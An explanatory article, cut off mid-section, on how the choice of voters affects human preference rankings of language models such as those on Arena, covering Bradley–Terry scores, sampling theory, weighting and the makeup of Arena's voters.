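# Sampling People for Human Preference Evaluations of Language Models

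## Preference votes, samples and populations

A human preference evaluation ranks language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by asking people which of two answers they like better. Most benchmarks cost less to run because they are fixed sets of questions that a program can mark against an answer key. But much of what people ask a chatbot has no single correct answer. There is no correct cover letter, for example, and two sound explanations of a mortgage may suit different readers. People have to judge such answers, so the ranking depends partly on who the judges are.

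A ranking from a million preference votes describes the preferences of the people who voted, on the subjects they happened to raise. It may also describe other people's preferences, depending on how the organisers found the voters.

### One comparison

The best-known setting is Chatbot Arena, a free public website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types any request, and two models answer side by side under the labels "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation if the choice is still unclear, then votes for one of the models, a tie, or "both are bad". The models' names stay hidden until after the vote to keep reputation out of the judgement, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking. Paid studies can demand more work. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026)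 required participants to hold a conversation of at least three turns and then compare the two models on five separate points.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, had voters compare pairs of answers instead of giving marks out of ten because a large crowd will not keep to one marking standard. Later evidence supports this choice. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. Among fourteen pairs of models that met often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet when voters picked a winner, the stronger model's share of those votes showed no trend in 2024. People had become harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which answer was better. The drawback of pairwise votes is that they are only relative,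 so a model can win every comparison against weak rivals and still give poor answers.

### From votes to a ranking

Counting wins would be unfair, since some models meet stronger opponents than others. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and that turns pairwise comparisons into one strength score per model. If model *i* has score *s<sub>i</sub>* and model *j* has score *s<sub>j</sub>*, then

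$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a lead of 1 gives the stronger model about a 73% chance. Only the gaps between scores matter, so analysts can set any one model's score to zero. They then find the scores that make the actual votes most probable. With those scores, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

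Take three models and 300 invented votes, 100 on each pair, with no ties:

| Pair | Votes for the first | Votes for the second | Wins the fitted scores predict for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 40 | 60.3 |
| B against C | 60 | 40 | 60.3 |
| A against C | 70 | 30 | 69.7 |

With C's score set to zero, the best-fitting scores are 0.42 for B and 0.83 for A. The predictions differ slightly from the votes because two score gaps have to fit three results. The same constraint lets the formula estimate missing comparisons. If A and C had never been compared, the other two rows alone would have implied that A beats C about 69% of the time.

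Arena publishes its scores on a larger scale, similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. On the usual chess scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, and A's lead over B in the table would be about 72 points. Real leads can be smaller. In the sample leaderboard that accompanies *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's ranking software, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is first with 1124 points and an earlier preview of the same model is second with 1098. If the chess scale applies, the first would beat the second in about 54 of 100 comparisons. The software also prints a margin of error for each score, which shrinks as votes are added but does not account for voters who are unrepresentative of the population being studied.

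The invented votes can show what that means. Suppose programmers cast 90 of the 100 votes on each pair and everyone else cast 10. The two groups feel the same about C. On A against B, the programmers favour A by 58 to 32, and the others favour B by 8 to 2. Together they produce exactly the table above, with A on top. Now let each group cast half the votes and keep its tastes. A wins only 42% of its comparisons with B, the scores become 0.66 for B and 0.58 for A, and B leads the ranking. No voter has changed an opinion and no model has changed an answer. (Ten votes are also far too few to establish an 8–2 split, which is a separate difficulty.)

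Some disagreement stays hidden no matter how the organisers weight the groups. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models, *a* to *f*. In one population, 60% of people rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. In another, ten equal groups hold ten different orders. Votes between any two models split the same way in both populations, so the Bradley–Terry ranking is the same. Everyone in the second population has a personal favourite among the top three models, but for 40% of people in the first, the best of those three is only their fourth choice.

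### Whose preferences?

The *target population* is the set of people whose preferences a ranking should describe, such as all adults in the United States. Organisers can rarely reach all of them. They can reach a pool of people, such as the visitors to a website or the members of a paid panel, and some people in that pool answer.

Either step can leave people out. AAPOR (2023), the professional association of American survey researchers, describes the first step in terms of *coverage*, which is how much of the target population the list or pool contains. Prolific, a British company that recruits paid participants for online studies, warns its customers that even its most balanced samples consist entirely of Prolific users, and so do not fully represent people who stay away from research platforms. The second step leaves people out even when the pool is excellent. In *Probability and Nonprobability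 Samples in Surveys*, Bailey and Brick (2024) describe a poll for which the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, contacted people at random. Among those who replied, the share of young people was 10 percentage points too low and the share of people with postgraduate degrees was 12 points too high.

The organisers first have to decide which population the sample should represent. About half of American adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). Pew Research Center (2026) put ChatGPT's users at 44% of adults, with 61% among those under 30 and 19% among those aged 65 and over. The public, current chatbot users and users of one product are therefore three populations, and a good sample of one can be a bad sample of another. A company choosing the default model for its existing customers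 should sample those customers, because a sample that mirrors the census would give a lot of weight to people who never use the product. A welfare office that wants a chatbot to answer questions about benefits should not sample only current chatbot users, since many of the people it serves may never have used one.

These populations differ in opinion as well as age. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, reports polling in which Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative. This difference in attitude does not mean that the two groups would rank models differently, but it is a reason to check whether they do.

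Defining the population as "users" still leaves open whether to sample users or their conversations. In *The Gender Gap in AI*, Park (2026) found for Pew that men and women now use chatbots at similar rates, but men use them more often. A random sample of users would therefore be roughly balanced by sex, while a random sample of conversations would give men more of the votes. Some evaluations settle this choice by collecting votes where people work. Copilot Arena, one of the specialised platforms that *DSArena* (2026) reviews, places its comparisons inside programmers' own coding tools, so its votes come from people who are writing code. A maker of coding assistants needs those votes, but they are of little use to anyone asking about the public.

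### Four kinds of sample

A *volunteer sample* consists of people who chose to take part, as Arena's visitors do. It is one kind of *convenience sample*, a sample of people who were easy to reach or who volunteered.

Organisers build a *census-matched sample* by filling quotas until its shares by age, sex and ethnicity resemble those in the census. Within each quota they take whoever is available and willing, so the result is not a random sample of the public.

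To draw a *stratified sample*, organisers divide the population into groups, or strata, and select a set number of people from each. These numbers need not be proportional to the groups' sizes, and organisers often recruit extra people from small groups.

A *probability sample* is drawn at random, with every member of the population having a known chance of selection above zero. Statisticians can use those chances to calculate how far the sample's result may be from the whole population's, as long as the people who decline do not differ much from those who take part.

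These kinds overlap. A random draw and a paid panel can both use strata to include enough people from small groups. In an example from Statistics Canada's *Probability sampling*, a random draw of 25,000 high school students from across the country would include only a little over 100 from Prince Edward Island, too few to study that province in detail. Setting a number for each province in advance solves this.

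If an organiser sets quotas for age and sex separately, a sample could meet both even if all the young people are women and all the old people are men, as Brown, Low and colleagues (2017) point out to British civil servants in *GSR quota sampling guidance*. Setting quotas for combinations of age and sex prevents this. Prolific uses combinations of five age brackets, two sexes and five ethnic groups, which make 50 cells. Prolific explains that it gives every cell one place and allocates the rest by census shares, and that participants then fill the places mostly on a first-come, first-served basis. In a sample of 300, a cell with 0.2% of the population has a proportional share of 0.6 people but gets one person, whose preferences then represent everybody in that cell.

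Quotas cannot correct for differences between people who take part and similar people who do not. Brown and colleagues imagine a survey of mental illness with the right numbers of men and women. The survey will still understate the illness if people who are ill tend to refuse. Likewise, a preference study may include the right number of women over 55, but only those who enjoy online tasks.

### People, topics and model pairs

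Each vote comes from a person comparing a pair of models on a topic. Organisers sample people, topics and model pairs at once, often using a different method for each. Recruiting people carefully does not improve the samples of topics or model pairs.

On Arena, people choose whether to take part and what to talk about. Topic alone can change a result substantially. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2, a weaker model from Meta, on 30 requests from each of several topics. Another language model judged the responses, so differences between voters did not affect the results. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% of those on film recommendations. If a fifth of the requests concern Python games and the rest concern films, GPT-4 wins 62% overall. With the proportions reversed, it wins 88%.

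When participants choose their own topics, different groups of people also tend to choose different topics. If older voters favour one model, they may have different tastes, or they may ask for different things but judge the answers as younger voters would. The votes alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. An organiser can break the link by assigning topics, but participants then have conversations they would never have started themselves.

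An algorithm usually chooses which models to pair. It collects more votes on pairs whose outcome is still uncertain, because comparing an excellent model with a terrible one reveals little. In a simulation by Chiang and colleagues, this reduced the votes needed for a given precision from 6,800 to 4,400 for the win rates, but only from 17,200 to 16,400 for the Bradley–Terry scores. Uneven pairing is also easier to correct than uneven sampling of people or prompts, because the organisers know how likely each pair was to appear and can give more weight to votes on the rare ones. They don't know how likely a given person was to visit the site, or to ask about Python once there.

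### What developers do with the votes

Chen and colleagues note that buyers use public leaderboards to choose models. Developers also put unreleased variants on Arena under code names, and visitors' votes can influence which variant goes on sale. Arena makes money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses.

Developers also use preference votes to train models. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer uses pairwise comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. This training usually uses the Bradley–Terry formula again, with scores for answers instead of models. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores. A biased sample of voters can put the wrong model at the top of a leaderboard, but buyers can ignore a leaderboard. Once the same bias is in the reward model, it affects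 the answers that every user receives, including users from groups the developer did not sample.

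## What sampling theory says about volunteers and recruited samples

Collecting more votes does not make up for a skewed set of voters. In 1936, the American magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to a postal poll and predicted a landslide for Alf Landon over President Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won every state except Maine and Vermont. According to *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015), the replies came mostly from the magazine's subscribers and from owners of cars and telephones, groups in which Roosevelt's voters were scarce. George Gallup and other early pollsters predicted the result reasonably well from much smaller samples. Statisticians can now calculate how much accuracy a large sample loses when it is skewed.

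### What a million volunteers are worth

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, split the error of a sample average into three factors:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here *f* is the fraction of the population that took part, σ is the standard deviation of the answer across the whole population, and ρ is the correlation between taking part and the answer. In a vote between two models, each person's answer is 1 if they prefer model A and 0 if they prefer model B, so the population average is A's share. Participation is coded the same way, with 1 for taking part and 0 for staying away. The correlation ρ is positive if A's supporters are more likely to take part than B's.

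The sample average differs from the population average by the covariance of the two columns divided by *f*. The covariance is the correlation between the columns multiplied by their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the second column is √(*f*(1−*f*)). Dividing that by *f* gives the middle factor. The derivation doesn't assume random sampling, so the result is also exact for a website or a paid panel, as long as people's recorded answers are their real ones.

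Suppose a million volunteers come from a country of 250 million adults, who are in truth evenly split between A and B. Then *f* is 0.004, the middle factor is 15.8 and σ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.005, the error is about 4 percentage points, and A wins 54% of the votes. Meng's *effective sample size* is the size of the simple random sample that would have the same expected squared error. It is very nearly

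$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

For the million volunteers this is 0.004016 × 40,000, or about 160 people.

A correlation of 0.005 is easy to overlook. In this example, it means about 43 in every 10,000 of A's supporters vote, compared with 37 in every 10,000 of B's. The usual margin of error for a million votes is 0.1 percentage points, so the organisers would report A's lead with great confidence. That lead is about 27 points on the Elo scale used in chess, roughly the gap between first and second place in LMArena's sample leaderboard.

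More votes from the same kind of people would not reduce the error. If two million volunteers voted and still split 54 to 46, the result would still be off by 4 points, about as accurate as a random sample of about 160 people. Only the reported margin of error would shrink, which would make us more confident in the wrong result. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

A random sample avoids the problem because only chance can connect taking part with the answer. The correlation is then around 1/√*N* in a population of *N* people, or 0.00006 for 250 million adults. It gets smaller as the population grows, which is why 1,000 random respondents can describe a country about as well as a city. The correlation among volunteers need not shrink this way. If ρ stayed at 0.005, a million volunteers from a country of 25 million adults would give about as accurate an estimate as a random sample of 1,670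 people, about ten times as many as for a country of 250 million.

The value of 0.005 is realistic for at least one recruited sample. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part in the 2016 Cooperative Congressional Election Study and supporting Donald Trump. The polling company YouGov drew most of the study's participants from its online panel and chose whom to invite so that the sample would resemble American adults. Meng guessed that all the polls late in the campaign together reached at most 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. At the same correlation, that many responses would measure Trump's support only about as accurately as 400 random respondents. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports that non-response still biased a poll of this type in the 2024 election.

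Meng could calculate the correlation because the election gave the true result. Researchers cannot calculate it from a sample alone, because the sample leaves out everyone who did not take part. No comparable result exists for chatbot preferences, so the correlation for preference votes is unknown. The figure of 160 is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for any real leaderboard.

A small sample with the same bias is no more accurate, but it is less misleading. If a panel of 500 people gave A 54%, the margin of error would be about 4.5 points, so the organisers could not rule out a tie.

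### Vaccine surveys with a known answer

Covid vaccination offered another chance to check surveys against the truth, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of the doses given. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three online surveys of American adults with the CDC's figures:

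| Survey | Typical number of answers | How people came to take part | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitation on Facebook | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a round | Text message or email from the Census Bureau | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a round | Panel recruited by post from randomly chosen addresses | 4 points |

By Meng's measure, the estimate from 250,000 weekly answers on Facebook in April 2021 was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The Axios–Ipsos survey's margin of error included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

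Both large surveys invited people at random rather than letting anyone take part. Facebook invited a random selection of its active users, and the Census Bureau drew households at random from those for which it had an email address or mobile number. Some people were missing from these lists, and many of those invited did not reply. Ipsos, by contrast, had drawn its panel from a nearly complete list of postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home.

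Differences in weighting explain only part of the gap. The Census Bureau weighted its answers by age, sex, education and race, but its estimate was still more than 10 points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one March round of the Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and sex, the main variables in the Facebook survey's weights. The result was 2 points too high, while the Facebook estimate for the same period was 11 points too high.

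Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two missed the CDC's figure. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) compared 34 surveys with a benchmark for vaccination among people aged 18 to 59. In 29 of them, the error was too large to be explained by chance, and the median error across all 34 was 9.8 points.

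Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, defended the Facebook survey on behalf of the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University, which ran it. They argued that Meng's framework applies only to estimates of a population average and makes no allowance for people who answer incorrectly, and that the survey did well at its intended purpose, which was mainly to compare places, periods and groups. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) offers some support, finding that such surveys can reveal relative patterns even where their overall rates are wrong. In the same study, the international version of the Facebook survey had about 25,000 responses in India and overestimated vaccination there by an average of 37 percentage points, compared with 14 points for a conventional survey of about 2,700 people.

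This defence matters here because a leaderboard consists of comparisons. Bradley and colleagues tested it by ranking the American states by vaccination rate. In March 2021 the rank correlation between the Facebook survey's figures and the CDC's was 0.31, so the survey put about two-thirds of all pairs of states in the right order, compared with half by guessing. By May the correlation had risen to 0.78, with nearly nine pairs in ten in the right order.

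A ranking of states can be accurate despite a large bias if the bias is about the same in every state. Similarly, voters who are unusually easy to please will be generous to both models, and a pairwise vote cancels this out. But if voters have an unusual taste for long answers and one model writes longer answers, the bias favors that model and doesn't cancel out.

### The cost of equal groups

Recruiting extra people from small groups, as organisers of stratified samples often do, usually makes the overall result less precise.

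If a study has 4,000 places and four groups make up 82%, 9%, 4% and 5% of the population, proportional allocation gives the third group only 160 places. An organiser who wants to compare the groups might give each one 1,000 places instead. To describe the whole population, the organiser then has to weight the answers. Each person in the largest group gets a weight of 0.82/0.25, or 3.28, and people in the other three get 0.36, 0.16 and 0.20.

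Uneven weights make an average less precise, because it depends heavily on a few people. The American statistician Leslie Kish measured this loss with another version of effective sample size, in which *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of person *i*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

The 4,000 weights add up to 4,000, and their squares add up to about 10,950. Kish's effective sample size is therefore 16,000,000/10,950, or about 1,460. Almost all of the loss comes from the largest group, in which 1,000 people have to represent 82% of the population.

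The next table compares three ways to allocate the places. The figures in brackets are approximate margins of error, in percentage points, for a vote close to even.

| Allocation | 82% group | 9% group | 4% group | 5% group | Effective size, whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 3,280 (±1.7) | 360 (±5.3) | 160 (±7.9) | 200 (±7.1) | 4,000 (±1.6) |
| Equal | 1,000 (±3.2) | 1,000 (±3.2) | 1,000 (±3.2) | 1,000 (±3.2) | 1,460 (±2.6) |
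| Compromise | 2,500 (±2.0) | 500 (±4.5) | 500 (±4.5) | 500 (±4.5) | 3,410 (±1.7) |

Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, explain that proportional allocation is best for the overall figure and equal allocation is best for the separate groups, but a compromise can work reasonably well for both. The compromise in the table makes the overall result only slightly less precise and still gives the 4% group three times as many people as proportional allocation would.

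These calculations assume that opinion varies equally within every group, which is not always true of preference votes. A group that splits 90 to 10 between two models varies less than one that splits 50 to 50, so fewer people are needed to measure it equally well. If some groups are much more divided than others, the best way to estimate the overall figure is to sample extra people from the more divided groups.

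Kish's and Meng's numbers are both called effective sample size, but they are different measures. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that Kish's reflects how uneven the weights are and leaves out selection bias. The 4,000 people in the example count as 1,460 only if those recruited from each group resemble the rest of that group. If they do not, the true figure could be much lower, as it was for the Facebook survey.

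### Repairing a skewed sample

Organisers can also adjust a sample after collecting it. In post-stratification, they divide the population into cells, such as women aged 30 to 44 with a university degree, and calculate the result for each cell. They then average these results, weighting each cell by its share of the target population. If young men are over-represented in the sample, their cells still count only in proportion to their share of the population.

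The adjustment corrects more of the skew if the cells are narrow, because the people inside each one are more alike. But narrow cells contain few participants, and some contain none. A method called multilevel regression with post-stratification deals with this by *partial pooling*, which means estimating each cell partly from its own data and partly from everyone else's. In its simplest form, with *n* participants in a cell,

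$$\text{estimate} = \frac{n}{n+k} \times \text{cell's own result} + \frac{k}{n+k} \times \text{overall average}$$

The analysts estimate *k* from the data, and it is larger when the cells seem to differ less. If *k* is 20 and average support for a candidate is 50%, a cell of three people who all support the candidate gets an estimate of 57%, not 100%. A cell of 300 people with 80% support gets an estimate of 78%, close to its own result.

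The best-known demonstration is a poll that Wang and colleagues ran on Microsoft's Xbox console during the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign. In total, 345,858 people answered at least once. Men were 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 were 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. Mitt Romney lost the election, but the raw answers had pointed to a landslide in his favor.

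Before their first answer, participants gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, political ideology and 2008 vote. The combinations of these traits formed 176,256 cells, with an average of about two participants in each. The model estimated an effect for each trait, pulled the effects of categories with few participants towards the average, and added up the relevant effects to estimate each cell. An empty cell of older women in Vermont would therefore get its estimate from other women, other older people and other Vermonters. Wang and colleagues weighted the cells with 2008 exit polls, so the method used no information from the election it was meant to predict.

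The day before the election, the adjusted estimate was 0.6 points from Barack Obama's actual share of the two-party vote. The median error across the 50 states and Washington, DC was 1.8 points. Even among women aged 65 and over, who are rare on a gaming platform, estimated support for Obama was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll.

This was a favourable case, however, because party, ideology and previous vote predict an American's vote very well. It is less clear what question would predict a preference between two chatbots equally well. Wang and colleagues also studied only one election, and did the analysis after it was over.

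This kind of repair can work only if the organisers have recorded the traits that influence both who takes part and what they prefer. Arena does not meet this condition because visitors can vote without giving their age, sex or education. Prolific's HUMAINE study recorded such traits and used a related weighting model.

Second, the participants in each cell must resemble the people in that cell who did not take part. Suppose regular chatbot users prefer A by 60 to 40 and everyone else prefers B by 60 to 40. Regular users make up half the population but 80% of a panel, and all these figures are the same at every age. A gets 56% in the panel instead of the true 50%, and weighting by age does not change the error. If the organisers had asked about chatbot use, they could have weighted by that and got 50%. But if the panel had contained only regular users, weighting could not have corrected the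 result, because there would have been no answers from other people to weight.

Pay can also make participants differ from otherwise similar people. Dai notes that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states. Researchers at Dai's August 2026 workshop were unsure how this level of pay affects who takes part.

Meng doubts that weighting can remove selection bias from large samples. Weighting often reduces the error, but eliminating it would require knowing each person's chance of taking part, which nobody knows for volunteers. When the population is large, even a small remaining correlation between whether people take part and how they answer greatly reduces the effective sample size.

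### When any voters will do

None of this repair is necessary if every group splits between the models in the same way, even if people within each group disagree. If 60% of programmers prefer A to B, and so do 60% of pensioners, a sample of only programmers gives the right answer for both groups.

Ranking two models requires even less. If programmers prefer model A by 80 to 20 and pensioners prefer it by 55 to 45, A ranks first in any mixture of the two groups, and the mixture affects only the size of its lead. This is the best argument for convenience samples, since it would allow a free website to produce the same ranking as an expensive panel.

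Survey experiments in social science offer some support. In these experiments, researchers randomly assign people to see different texts or questions and measure how their opinions change. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, examined 27 experiments run on nationally representative samples and then repeated on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Earlier work had found similar average effects in the two kinds of sample, and Coppock and colleagues wanted to know why. People might all react in much the same way, or they might react differently but for reasons unrelated to joining Mechanical Turk. In the second case, a website that attracts different people could give different results.

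They compared the effects within 16 subgroups, defined by age, education, sex, race, ideology and party. In 59 of 393 comparisons, or 15%, the two samples differed by a statistically significant amount. Chance alone would produce about 20 such differences. In no subgroup did the two samples show significant effects in opposite directions. Within each experiment, most subgroups had effects close to the overall average, so Coppock and colleagues concluded that the samples agreed because people reacted alike. (The paper describes its data as 101,745 survey responses. According to *Errata On Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)*, that total counts some survey rounds more than once, and the analyses used 69,599 observations. The estimates are unchanged.)

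The subgroups were fairly small and the categories were broad. Race, for instance, was recorded only as white or nonwhite. The study could have missed differences between narrower groups, and Coppock and colleagues expected larger samples to reveal some differences, though not big ones.

A bigger obstacle to applying the result to chatbots is that an experimental effect is a change in opinion, while a model's share of the votes is a level of support. Two groups with very different opinions can change by the same amount. Suppose an article about immigration raises support for a policy from 20% to 25% in one group and from 70% to 75% in another. A study of either group would give the right effect but the wrong level of support for the country. A model's share of the votes can therefore depend on who votes even where experimental effects do not.

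Coppock and colleagues also left out *conjoint experiments*, in which people typically choose between two options, such as political candidates, whose features vary at random. This design is the most similar to a vote between two chatbot answers. Coppock and colleagues' results make it plausible that different groups would rank models alike, but testing this requires collecting votes on models and knowing the voters' backgrounds.

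The closer two models are, the more accurately a sample must reflect the population's preferences to rank them correctly. A 4-point bias leaves A well ahead if the whole population prefers it to B by 70 to 30, but can put B first if the split is 52 to 48.

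## Votes from volunteers in public chatbot arenas

The leading models on Arena are so close that a small bias could reorder them. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on its main text leaderboard, using 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was tenth with 1,501. On the chess scale, the first would win about 54 of 100 votes against the tenth. A bias of 4 percentage points, as in the example of the million volunteers, corresponds to slightly more than the 26-point gap between them. Arena does not choose its voters, so the size of any such bias depends on who decides to vote.

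### How people come to vote

Arena attracts people by letting them use models for free. It doesn't suggest prompts, because Chiang and colleagues wanted requests that reflected real use and thought people would be more eager to take part if they could ask anything. They also deleted conversations that mentioned a model or its maker by name, since a vote is no longer blind if the voter can tell which model wrote an answer.

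By January 2024, after nine months, Arena had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. The conversations were in more than 100 languages, but 77% were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. Arena was then collecting one or two thousand votes a day, with spikes when it added new models or updated the leaderboard. The spikes suggest that many voters followed AI news.

The site has since grown to more than 10 million monthly visitors, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, according to *$100M in eight months*, a mid-2026 message from Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos. Most of those votes don't count toward the text ranking. Arena also ranks models that make images, videos and websites, and it ignores votes cast when visitors pick two named models to compare.

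There were also eight or nine conversations for every vote. Many visitors only want to chat with one model, and until recently they had no influence on the rankings. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in March 2026 the site began turning 10% of these direct chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and it has counted the resulting votes since 12 May.

This changes who votes as well as how many votes Arena collects, since some of the new votes come from people who came to do a task and did not plan to compare models. Their prompts are longer and harder, and more of them concern coding. Arena also found two new biases in these votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if a model from the same developer had written the earlier replies in the conversation. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

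### Who the voters are

Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models, and warned that this might bias the results. Arena now describes its users as a global community of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but doesn't say how many of each there are.

Participation is uneven in the public voting log used by Chen and colleagues. Voters are identified only by a scrambled code derived from their network address. This is a rough guide to individuals, because an office may share one address and a person with a phone and a laptop may have several. The most active 1% of these codes, about 4,000, cast 22% of the votes on models that had stayed the same. They averaged 70 votes each, compared with 2.5 for the other 394,000.

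Arena sets no limit on votes per person. Another vote from the same visitor adds information about that visitor's taste and about one more prompt, but it does not represent people who have never heard of the site. Arena nevertheless tells visitors that more voting makes the leaderboard more representative. Angelopoulos compares voting on Arena to democracy, although an election has a register of voters and gives each of them one vote.

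The most active voters do not necessarily have unusual tastes. Chen and colleagues found that people became harder to please over time whether or not the analysis included the most active 1%. They did not report whether excluding those voters would change the ranking of models, which would be a more useful test here.

### Careless and hostile votes

Arena's voters aren't paid to read carefully, and anyone can try to raise a favourite model's ranking. To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues took 160 random battles between GPT-4 Turbo, which was OpenAI's best model at the time, and each of two weaker models. Graduate students at Berkeley judged the same answers without seeing the models' names, checking facts with a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each battle.

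| Opponent of GPT-4 Turbo | Crowd agrees with experts | Experts agree with each other | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, crowd | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 73% and 78% | 90% | 81% | 89% and 87% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74% and 83% | 79% | 76% | 83% and 89% |

Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap between crowd and experts to voters who missed factual errors, and concluded that the votes were of decent quality. But I would not rely on the agreement rates, because both pairings were so lopsided.

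A voter who always picked GPT-4 Turbo without reading the responses would have agreed with the experts in roughly 83% to 89% of battles, or somewhat less if the win rates count a tie as half a win. The win rates are more reassuring, since the crowd and the experts both put the same model first by a wide margin. Neither comparison is much help in judging whether Arena's voters are representative, because Berkeley graduate students probably resemble Arena's early users more than they resemble the public.

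Chiang and colleagues also tried a test for suspicious voters. It compares each vote from a network address with all earlier votes on the same two models and calculates how unusual the new vote is. If only 10% of earlier voters preferred the weaker model, a vote for that model gets a value of about 0.1. The test then combines the values of all votes from that address. At its stricter setting, four votes in a row with a value of 0.1 can be enough to flag the address. The test checks each address at five random points in its first 100 votes, so that cheaters cannot plan around the checks.

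They tested it on 25 ordinary users and 25 whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, including one who typed "hi" a hundred times. The strict setting flagged 13 of the 25 bad users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. A looser setting flagged 21 bad users but wrongly flagged eight ordinary ones. The bad users it missed tended to behave normally some of the time.

Such a filter detects people who repeatedly disagree with earlier voters, so it could flag sincere voters from groups that rarely visit Arena. If the early voters were mostly programmers, for example, it could flag people for misconduct when they simply have different tastes.

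Bad votes that get through can change model rankings. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) found that if 10% of votes were careless or hostile, models could move by up to five places. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing two votes from a set of about 57,000 Arena votes changed which model ranked first.

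The second result shows that the top two models were practically tied, so their order meant very little. Huang and colleagues searched for the most influential votes to remove, and deleting two at random would almost never have changed that order.

### What Arena knows about its voters

Arena would need information about its voters to weight their votes to a population. Its *Privacy Policy* lists city, state, country, postal code and age as demographic data that users may provide. It does not list sex, ethnicity or education. Arena may also automatically log network addresses and approximate locations, and may add information from outside data providers.

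Arena holds less data on some voters than the policy allows it to collect, but it could probably weight many votes by country and some by age. Weighting would help if, say, Americans were over-represented and had different tastes from Indians, but it would not correct for the difference that Chiang and colleagues worried about, between people who enjoy testing new models and people who don't. Outside researchers can do even less, because the log that Chen and colleagues studied records the language of each prompt but no traits of the voter.

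A short questionnaire asking a random selection of voters about their age, sex, education, occupation and use of chatbots would be a cheap improvement. Arena could then at least describe its voters and check whether different groups rank the models differently. Some people would refuse to answer, and those who had never visited the site would still be missing.

### Rankings by topic, language and style

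Arena publishes many separate rankings, which group votes by the type of prompt rather than the type of voter. Arena (2026) files 3,086,586 text votes, a third of the total, under software and IT services. The *Leaderboard Changelog*, published when the company was called LMArena, describes how the system assigns prompts to occupational fields and identifies "expert" prompts, 5.5% of the total, by their specificity and depth of reasoning. A student who pastes in a medical exam question therefore contributes to the medicine ranking.

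These rankings can correct for an unusual mix of topics. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes on software and 45% of votes on everything else. If software makes up a third of the votes, the two models tie. A company whose staff ask about software only 10% of the time can reweight the topics and find that A would win 46.5% of votes. But the votes on everything else still come from Arena's visitors, and the programmers among them may judge a recipe differently from most people. Similarly, a Spanish-language ranking reflects the preferences of Spanish speakers who found Arena and decided to vote.

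The style-adjusted ranking deals with a different problem. Voters may reward an answer for being long or nicely formatted, with headings, lists and bold type, even if its content is no better. Arena handles this by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j + \beta x)}}$$

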